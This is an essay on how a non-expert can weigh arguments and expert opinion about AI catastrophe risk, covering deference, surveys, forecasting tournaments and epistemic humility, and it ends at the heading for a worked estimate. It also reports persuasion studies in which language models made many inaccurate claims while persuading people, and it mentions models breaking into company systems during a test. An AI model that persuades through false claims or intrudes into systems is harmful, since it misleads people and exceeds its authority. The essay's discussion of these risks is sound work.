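Suppose that 1,000 people read the case for AI catastrophe, that 50 of them would find it convincing whether or not it was sound, and that only those 50 go to work on AI safety. Everyone in the field would then believe the case, but their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would agree even if the case were unsound. To learn anything, a reader would need to know how many people had considered the case carefully and rejected it, and those people are hard to count because they mostly work on other things.

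Machine learning researchers are not a neutral sample either, because people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone have an obvious reason not to build it. Surveys can also miss some of the people who worry about AI. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) observed that people who care about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk.

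Changes of mind are less vulnerable to this problem. Grace was not convinced when she first heard the argument, and Karnofsky publicly dismissed it before coming to take it seriously. Their changes of mind are stronger evidence than the agreement of someone who was convinced on first hearing. But communities tend to celebrate converts and forget people who drifted away, so the known cases are a selected sample too.

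### Counting an argument twice

An expert's probability already includes the arguments the reader has checked. Suppose a reader and an expert both started at 5%. The reader checks an argument, gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, and moves to 14%. The expert has considered the same argument and a lot of other evidence, and is at 30%. Moving from 5% to 30% takes a total likelihood ratio of 8.1. A reader who multiplies their updated odds by 8.1 counts the checked argument twice and gets 56%, nearly twice the expert's probability.

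If the expert also gave the argument a ratio of 3, the rest of the expert's evidence has a ratio of 8.1 / 3, or 2.7. A reader who fully trusts the expert about the rest should multiply their odds by 2.7 and end at 30%. If the reader has checked the argument carefully and thinks it deserves a ratio of only 1.5, they should use 1.5 in place of the expert's 3, keep the 2.7 for everything else, and end at 18%.

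Experts rarely publish their opinions in a form that lets readers use them only for the arguments they cannot check. Carlsmith comes closest by giving each premise its own probability, so a reader can replace one number and keep the rest. When an expert gives only an overall estimate, such as 25%, the reader can only guess how much of it came from arguments they have already considered. If the expert relies mainly on Yudkowsky's list, that share may be nearly all of it.

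### Whether an argument makes its author irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that once we know someone's argument, their status should matter much less. A geologist's bare assertion about rocks deserves more belief than a delinquent teenager's, because the geologist probably has good reasons for it. But if both explain their reasons in full, we can judge the reasons directly. Authority is evidence of a good argument, which is in turn evidence of the truth, so we need authority less once we can see the argument. Yudkowsky grants that authority never becomes entirely irrelevant, because a real authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and hearing the evidence someone considered doesn't reveal what they missed.

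The philosopher Brian Weatherson examined the opposite principle in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* It holds that once somebody has judged a question from some evidence, the judgment replaces the evidence, so counting both would be double counting. Weatherson argues that the principle is false and that some popular views about how to respond to disagreement depend on it. One of his objections is that it leads to a regress, since a person can then judge how far to trust their first judgment, and the new judgment would replace the old one.

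Each principle describes a real situation. An expert's opinion adds nothing if the reader has all the expert's evidence and can assess it equally well. Anyone who has looked at AI's results on open mathematical problems is close to this situation for Yudkowsky's point 1. The reader's own assessment adds almost nothing if the expert has all the reader's evidence and assesses it much better, which is the situation most readers are in for point 23, on the mathematics of an AI that lets people shut it down.

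Linda Zagzebski takes the stronger view in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them, because someone who keeps mixing in their own less reliable judgment will be wrong more often. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a reader is independently right 60% of the time. When they disagree, the authority is still right 86% of the time, so the reader should always adopt the authority's answer. But the reader's opinion does affect how confident to be, because the authority is right 93% of the time when the two agree.

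Critics such as Jennifer Lackey object that people who have set their own reasons aside can't notice when an authority tells them something outrageous. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers instead. Zagzebski's view also gives little help to a reader choosing between Yudkowsky and LeCun, because the reader must first decide which of them is the authority.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

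Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001 almost nobody could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. The esoteric question will have become exoteric, meaning that ordinary people can answer it, and they can then check whose predictions were right.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, tried to apply this test in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk. He gave six examples:

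- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to produce an AI that would suddenly transform the world.
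- By the early 2010s, he treated arguments for AI risk that still had important gaps as close to decisive.
- He relied on mathematical arguments about coherent preferences that later critics found to imply little about real AI systems.
- He had not publicly acknowledged this mixed record.

Only the first two are clear failures. Garfinkel called the whole set cherry-picked and said a fuller review would surely look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

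The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He thought Yudkowsky's record justified deferring to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's. Ngo also observed that the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this better evidence than anything in the post. But the shift is weaker evidence if deference caused some of it, as Garfinkel suspected.

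Garfinkel later conceded that he had not really defended his main claim, because he never weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and original contributions. He also thought that he should have explained how he chose the examples and that he might drop the one about coherence. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He found the nanotechnology prediction especially relevant because Yudkowsky had founded an organization partly in response to it, and because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current view of AI.

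Failures that a critic has picked out show that an author can be confidently wrong, but not how often. Garfinkel also could not have included a success Yudkowsky had three years after Garfinkel wrote. In February 2022, Christiano published a disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in favor of Yudkowsky on that question. One question can't establish a general record, but the two men chose this one before they knew the answer.

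Ngo and Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker and probably overconfident, but they disagreed about how much weight to give his estimates. Garfinkel wanted to give them no special weight, while Ngo wanted to correct them for overconfidence and then give them a good deal of weight. In one of Ngo's examples, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and Ngo is 10% sure. If Ngo halves the 90% to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result a weight of 30% and his own estimate 70%, he ends up with a credence of about 20%.

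Taking someone's ideas seriously and adopting their credence are different kinds of deference. An original thinker can show a reader which possibilities to examine even if the thinker's probabilities are unreliable. A reader who has worked through Yudkowsky's list has already taken his ideas seriously, and need not give his near-certainty extra weight because he thought of them. Ngo argued that in big-picture forecasting, and even in decisions about which projects to fund, knowing which ideas to take seriously usually matters more than having exact credences. Rohin Shah replied that this might be true for researchers, but that people making decisions now need the numbers too. For example, someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing a deadly pandemic matters 10,000 times less than it otherwise would, while someone below 50% should at most halve its importance.

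### What recent surveys found

Four recent sources can help readers make their estimates, though each concerns a different outcome. Grace and colleagues published their results in October 2025 but collected the answers in October 2023. The summit survey covers 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk.

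| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts on the institute's panel, May to June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
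| 272 AI experts in the MIT study | A catastrophic outcome by 2030, for each risk separately | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

In the last row, which looks the most alarming, the MIT researchers counted $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Because these thresholds are so low, the figures are almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

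The summit question comes closest to the outcome of Carlsmith's premises, but it doesn't mention AI. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they are today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not be bad. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A commenter complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting some of those ideas. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the group leaned towards one school of thought.

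The researchers surveyed in 2023 were a much broader group, and Grace and colleagues found that most kinds of researcher had responded at similar rates. But the respondents' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance that machines could do every job until 2116. Those should be nearly the same event, yet the answers were 69 years apart, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to the difference between 5% and 10%.

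Some researchers objected to the survey altogether. Tim van Erven, who works on machine learning, took part but told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts' *FAQ* shows that at least 95% of the respondents who received each of the two types of question mentioning extinction answered it, so critics who suspected that only a handful had answered were wrong. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the respondents may have had different events in mind.

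Even the organizers of an expert survey can misread its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of those outcomes. It had to correct this in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel.

The most useful finding may be the gap between 2% and 10%. In the institute's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the rapid scenario much better, though robots are still far from matching people at physical work. A reader who is confident that AI will keep advancing quickly has reason to favor an estimate closer to 10% than to 2%.

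### A tournament designed to change minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts would agree if they had enough time and a reason to listen to each other. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats that included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, first alone and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

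The groups still disagreed widely about AI at the end. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the full report, which found that the groups' views converged very little after months of argument and differed most on AI.

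A smaller attempt in April and May 2023 had a similar result. Eleven people skeptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it spent weeks reading and debating. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups had heard the other side's best arguments, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the gap. Different priors might explain more.

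By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI's performance on hard tests, which both groups had underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
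|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the AI experts. That is far too high, because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. Each result alone gives a ratio between 2 and 4, and the right figure is probably not much higher.

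The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason not to rely on a single expert.

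The institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates of risk, so a reader can't use these scores to decide whether 12% or 2.13% is closer to the truth. But the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than has since occurred. Anyone who adopts their view of how well people would cope with advanced AI should still put the risk higher than they did, because such AI now seems likely to arrive sooner than they thought.

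### Whether laypeople can choose between experts at all

Some philosophers think Goldman's criteria can't help novices, the people who need them most. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that the criteria pick out reliable experts, but argues that applying them well takes expertise that novices lack. Citing the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, he points out that convincing replies may show only familiarity with a subject and skill in rhetoric. He expects well-prepared debaters to seem more convincing than genuine experts who have not practiced debating.

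Even agreement among experts, which seems easier to judge, is hard for a novice to interpret. People who reject climate science often accept that most scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To answer them, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Some reliance is healthy, as when a biologist trusts the theory of evolution without having studied it closely, and the right amount differs by field. Levy concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will therefore extend that trust to other sources that don't deserve it.

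The AI debate fits this description well. Skeptics describe AI safety as an echo chamber, and safety researchers reply that many machine learning experts have never studied the arguments. To decide how much each charge matters, a reader has to know how people in both fields form their opinions, which is hard to learn from outside.

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), which argues that ordinary people with internet access can judge whom to trust even if they can't judge the science. They can look up who has relevant training and does active research, who has misled people before, who keeps repeating claims without answering criticism, and whether the active researchers agree. Her main example is global warming, where nearly all these tests favor the same side. On AI risk, the most honored researchers disagree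 with each other and the question doesn't fall within a single field, so readers can use her method to exclude cranks but not to choose between Christiano, LeCun and Yudkowsky.

Levy is therefore closer to the truth about finding the right expert on AI risk, but a reader who wants a probability doesn't have to find that expert. Someone who thinks the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters are equally likely to be right can average 12% and 2.13% to get about 7% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Trusting the wrong group completely would cause a larger error than giving it half the weight. The reader still has to decide which groups to include in the average, and people who already trust the summit attendees will want to include them.

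## How far to trust an argument you cannot refute

After checking some points on Yudkowsky's list and using expert opinion for others, a reader will still find some that seem right and they can't fault. For most people, point 23, on shutting down an AI, will be one of them. If a reader tries their best to refute an argument and fails, they should trust it somewhat more, but how much more depends on how good they are at finding errors in arguments of that kind.

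### Rival explanations of Noah's flood

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (published in January 2013 and reposted in 2019), Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*, and finding him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

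Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. The story of Noah's flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

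He adds that this is the correct use of probability. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence for its conclusion, and he should keep his prior. He applies the policy only to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about and trusts his own reasoning about most other things.

Alexander admits that the policy has drawbacks. He thinks people who never learn this caution are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The policy also needs a trustworthy authority to fall back on. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a critique of mainstream diet advice, frightened him because it made a strong case that the medical establishment can be badly wrong, and he had no good way to tell whether its author was another Velikovsky.

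The writer Chris Hallquist commented that in long disputes he had followed, such as the one over evolution and creationism, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander replied that the creationism dispute is unusual, because he had never been at risk of believing creationism and because experts had answered it point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistory. Experts have also replied in detail in the dispute over AI risk, but most readers are not already sure of the answer.

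### What finding no flaw is worth

Suppose a reader would find no flaw in the case for catastrophe 90% of the time if the case were true, and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises a 5% prior to 7%. For a more skilled reader who would miss the flaw in a false case only 9% of the time, the same result has a ratio of 90/9, or 10, and raises the same prior to 34%.

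| Chance of finding no flaw in a false case | Likelihood ratio | A 0.1% prior becomes | A 5% prior becomes | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.15% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.3% | 14% | 75% |
| 9% | 10 | 1% | 34% | 91% |

Someone who misses 60% of flaws can never get a ratio above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however compelling every step seems. Alexander can estimate his own miss rate from the crackpots who convinced him. At most one of their four explanations of the flood is right, so at least three false arguments had convinced him, and he had caught none of them. By the rule of succession, he should expect to miss the next false argument 80% of the time, which limits his ratio to 1.25.

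These calculations assume that an argument is sound whenever its conclusion is true, but people also make bad arguments for true conclusions. Suppose that, if catastrophe is coming, this argument has only a 50% chance of being sound. If catastrophe is coming, the skilled reader would then find no flaw about 50% of the time instead of 90%. The ratio falls from 10 to 5.5, and the 5% prior becomes 22%.

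Finding a flaw is evidence too. The less skilled reader finds one in 10% of true cases and 40% of false ones, so finding one lowers the 5% to 1.3%. This assumes that the reader is fair, but people tend to find imaginary flaws in arguments they dislike. Someone who sees a flaw in 50% of true cases and 60% of false ones should lower their estimate only from 5% to 4.2%.

Multiplying the ratios for a long list of points is valid only if the points are conditionally independent. If they are, ten ratios of 1.5 raise a 5% prior to 75%. But a reader who misses one error in an unfamiliar field may miss the others for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that the reader can't judge the field at all and would accept any well-made point, and that otherwise the 90% and 60% figures apply to each point independently. If all ten points survive, the most likely reason is that the reader would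 have accepted anything, so the combined ratio is only 1.34 and the 5% prior rises to 6.6%.

### Knowing that an argument is misleading

People know that things move even if they can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing does. They know that 1 doesn't equal 0 even after seeing a trick proof that it does. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that people can have this kind of knowledge about controversial subjects too. He thinks someone can know that the Holocaust happened, or that vaccines don't cause autism, even after spending time on a contrary argument, finding each step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He calls such an argument "apparently flawless".

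A person who can't fault an argument against a well-supported belief has to decide whether it is more likely that the belief is wrong or that somebody clever has produced a misleading argument. Fantl says he meets clever, misleading arguments all the time. Any controversial question attracts intelligent people who want to make a convincing case, so meeting such a case is unsurprising and should change a belief very little. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who considers this an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, because the person keeps their belief out of respect for their own limitations.

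Lacking expertise can make it easier to keep one's knowledge when faced with an argument one cannot refute. Suppose an amateur and a statistician are both 99.9% sure that psychic powers don't exist. Both read a statistical analysis suggesting that such powers do exist, and neither finds a mistake. An amateur who misses 60% of flaws should still be 99.85% sure, while a statistician who misses 9% should fall to 99%, because the statistician would probably have noticed any mistake. Fantl adds that this holds only if the amateur's original belief rests on evidence the amateur can judge.

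He also discusses a case, adapted from Todd Dilling, in which an amateur does have to give up a belief. A surgeon tells an injured worker that their wrist is broken. The worker then sees the X-ray in the company doctor's office, with a note saying that no fracture is visible. The worker can't interpret X-rays, but this evidence would be surprising if the wrist were broken, so they no longer know that it is. If the worker had been certain that the company doctor would produce something like this, seeing it should change little. A persuasive case for AI catastrophe is more like the expected X-ray, since talented people have spent two decades improving it and would probably have made it persuasive even if the risk were low.

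The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne agrees that people can keep their knowledge in some of these cases, but doubts that they keep it because they are amateurs. When an industry-funded paper denies that smoking causes cancer, he thinks someone can dismiss it because they know the medical consensus and who paid for the paper. Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who reflects on Fantl's advice. An expert who found the argument flawless would have to change their mind, at least a little. The amateur stays confident only because they never did the work of becoming an expert, which seems a poor reason for confidence.

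Fantl replies that the amateur could just as well expect an expert to find the mistake. If the amateur learns that an expert looked and found nothing, they have new evidence and may lose their knowledge.

The arithmetic supports Fantl on this point. Take the reader who moved from 5% to 7% after finding no flaw, and suppose an expert who misses 9% of flaws hasn't yet read the argument. If the two make mistakes independently, the expert has a 15% chance of finding no flaw either, which would raise the reader's credence to 44%, and an 85% chance of finding one, which would lower it to just under 1%. The average is still 7%, so imagining the expert's verdict gives the reader no reason to change their credence. But hearing the actual verdict would change it far more than reading the argument did, which is a good reason to follow Ballantyne and find out what experts concluded.

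### Readers who don't already know the answer

Fantl's conclusion applies to people who already know that the argument's conclusion is false. A reader with a 5% or 10% credence in catastrophe doesn't know that it won't happen, and so can't dismiss Yudkowsky's arguments as misleading on that basis. Such a reader should use the likelihood ratio, both for arguments that the risk is high and for arguments that it is low. Someone who can't find a fault in the 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog should be no more impressed by that than by their failure to refute Yudkowsky.

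Some people feel it is obvious that machines won't kill everyone. Fantl thinks people can know something because it feels obvious, for instance when that feeling draws on a lifetime of experience. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's feelings about a specialized question haven't been shaped by a fair sample of the relevant facts. Ballantyne's objection is strong on this question, because nobody has experience of living alongside machines that surpass people at everything.

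Others say they know the argument is wrong because every earlier prediction of the end of the world was wrong. Fantl calls this reasoning the "here-we-go-again" induction. He would like it to work, because it would let people dismiss the latest argument for a racist conclusion without studying the statistics. But he found that it proves too much. Opponents of abortion use it when they compare arguments about who counts as human with old defenses of slavery, and a similar induction over discarded scientific theories would cast doubt on current science. It has a further weakness as a reply to predictions of extinction, because if an earlier one had been correct, nobody would have been left to record it.

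People who do claim to know face a puzzle called the dogmatism paradox, which philosophers usually attribute to Saul Kripke. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't must then be misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. So you may apparently ignore everything anyone later says in Tom's defense, which is absurd. Gilbert Harman answers that new evidence can destroy your knowledge. After hearing a good witness, you no longer know that Tom did it, so you no longer know that the witness is misleading you.

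Probabilities make the mistake easier to see. If you are 99% sure that Tom is guilty, and a witness gives testimony that is 20 times as likely if Tom is innocent as if he is guilty, your confidence should fall to 83%. So even when you were 99% sure of his guilt, you should have been only 83% sure that such testimony, if it came, would be misleading.

Fantl accepts Harman's solution for surprising evidence, but thinks it rarely applies to arguments people should have expected. Someone who is 99% sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe should have expected to meet clever arguments that it will. If they didn't expect AI models to break into real companies' systems during a test, they can't set that evidence aside as they might those arguments.

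Another critic complains that Fantl's advice rewards people for not listening. If a panel of historians is about to argue on television against something you know, hearing them might destroy your knowledge, so you would do better to change the channel. Thinking in probabilities avoids this problem. Someone who is 99% sure loses nothing by listening, provided they adjust their confidence by the right amount.

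### What persuades people

An argument's persuasiveness is an unreliable guide to its soundness. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments for a new university exam, and made the arguments either strong or weak. Students who thought the exam wouldn't affect them agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to take the exam paid attention to quality, and extra weak arguments did not persuade them. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that people who care but can't judge the arguments, like many readers of a 43-point list, will also rely on simple cues such as how many arguments there are.

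The largest study of persuasion by AI also found that quantity matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

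The researchers told the models to use various strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and providing facts and evidence. Asking for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

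Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained under 6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

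Participants seem to have responded to how much information they received, and whether it was true apparently made little difference. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

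Later work found that telling a model to provide facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. The instruction to provide facts that Hackenburg and colleagues had used made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, lowering its effect from 17 points to 13, but made the other models slightly more persuasive.

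In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had the models argue against whatever each participant already believed. The models were persuasive on both sides of both issues, the minimum wage and college tuition. This repeats Alexander's experience with the crackpots on a much larger scale, since opposite positions can't both be right. Policy opinions depend partly on values, so the result doesn't give an error rate for factual questions about AI. But anyone who asks a chatbot to make the case for or against AI catastrophe may end up closer to whichever side they asked for. Conversation makes this worse, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one.

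### Surprising claims that turn out to be true

A policy of rejecting every surprising argument will usually be right, because most surprising claims are false. Another of Alexander's essays, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Rock is Strong*, describes a security guard at a pillow store who hears noises at night and learns to assume they are the wind. If there is a noise every night and a burglary once every ten years, the guard is right 99.97% of the time. But he is useless to the store, because he will also ignore the burglar.

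People who dismissed continental drift, or the idea that doctors should wash their hands, were following a policy that usually works. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold it won in 2025. A reader who can't evaluate a surprising claim will sometimes be wrong whichever policy they follow. Using the likelihood ratio, they will at least adjust their estimate a little, and they can then decide whether a small probability of disaster is worth acting on.

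Alexander says he keeps his prior, but also that he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. These two descriptions of his policy are consistent only because his prior on Velikovsky's ancient history was close to zero, since almost all professors of archaeology reject it. Someone who follows the same policy on AI and defers to the profession would start at 5% or 10%, based on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so epistemic learned helplessness would not lead them to a credence near zero.

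In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what a technology as radical as AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He therefore prefers not to trust anybody's forecast, and he is uneasy when people argue themselves into worrying about AI. He thinks destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society might adapt, so people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch. He favored going ahead with the technology. Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) links to an interview in which he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain.

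Cowen's remark about pessimism is a claim about the likelihood ratio. If thinking about the future produces convincing stories of disaster whether or not disaster is coming, those stories are not evidence that it is coming.

Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander says people had reasoned the same way for years about when powerful AI would arrive, though something can happen soon even if nobody knows when it will happen. He also imagines astronomers spotting a huge alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would find that reassuring.

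Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to expect safety, but it is no reason to expect disaster either. A reader's estimate depends on what they compare AI to. Someone who sees AI as one more major technology, and counts 50 earlier ones that didn't wipe out humanity, still gets a 1 in 52 chance of extinction, or about 2%, from the rule of succession. Someone who thinks AI is more like the starship will start much higher. Cowen's stronger argument is about policy. A person can accept a 5% risk of catastrophe and still think that giving governments control over AI would be worse.

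### Testing your own error detection

One commenter on Alexander's essay, celandine13, thought he was too pessimistic about people's ability to judge strange claims. When a claim interested her, she checked Wikipedia and read one scholarly paper, then read more papers and asked experts if she was still unsure. She had done this for AI and felt her picture was more or less accurate. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Feeling able to spot errors is not enough, so a reader needs some kind of score.

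Readers can use settled disputes to estimate how much weight to give an argument they can't refute. They collect arguments from both sides, read each one without looking up the outcome, and record whether they found a serious flaw. Suppose a reader finds no flaw in nine of ten arguments for true conclusions and in six of ten for false conclusions. The rule of succession puts their chance of finding no flaw at 10/12 (83%) when the conclusion is true and 7/12 (58%) when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so an argument they can't refute should raise a 5% prior only to 7%. Twenty arguments give only a rough estimate, but it is better than a guess.

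The test works only if the reader doesn't already know which side was right. Someone who accepts evolution can easily see through creationism. Old medical controversies and resolved forecasting questions from unfamiliar fields are more suitable, especially if someone else chooses them. The arguments should also be about as long and as skillful as the ones the reader wants to judge, since a reader who catches errors in careless blog posts may still miss them in Yudkowsky's writing. The reader could also ask a friend or a chatbot to take a set of sound articles and plant an error in half of them. Planted errors are probably easier to find than the kind a sincere expert makes, so a good score may overstate the reader's ability.

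A different kind of test is to read the best case on both sides and write down a credence after each text, for example after the Bentham's Bulldog review and again after Harms's reply. If the credence goes from 5% to 30%, back to 6% and then up to 25%, the reader is repeating Alexander's experience with Velikovsky and should treat each text as much weaker evidence than it feels. A reader who can predict that the next rebuttal will lower their credence should lower it before reading the rebuttal. Readers may also believe whatever they read last, so it helps to change which side goes first from one dispute to the next.

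Before reading a rebuttal, the reader can also list the flaws they suspect, then compare their list with the critic's. Someone who has read Yudkowsky's list could do this with Christiano's disagreements. If they find ten of Christiano's objections convincing but had thought of only two of them, they are probably missing most of the weaknesses in arguments of this kind. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano may be wrong, and objections tend to look convincing until someone answers them.

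Scores will differ by subject. A software engineer might catch most errors in an argument about testing AI systems and almost none in one about evolution or international politics. They could reasonably use a ratio of 3 or more for the first argument and close to 1 for the others. A reader who can't follow the mathematics in point 23 would find no flaw whether the argument was right or wrong, so failing to refute it should not change their credence.

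## A complete estimate, worked from list to credence

In this example, a reader has ten hours to estimate how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, the outcome of Carlsmith's six premises. Before opening his report or Yudkowsky's list, the reader writes down 10% as a first guess. That guess and all the inputs below are illustrative, and another careful reader could choose quite different ones.

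### Ten hours and six numbers

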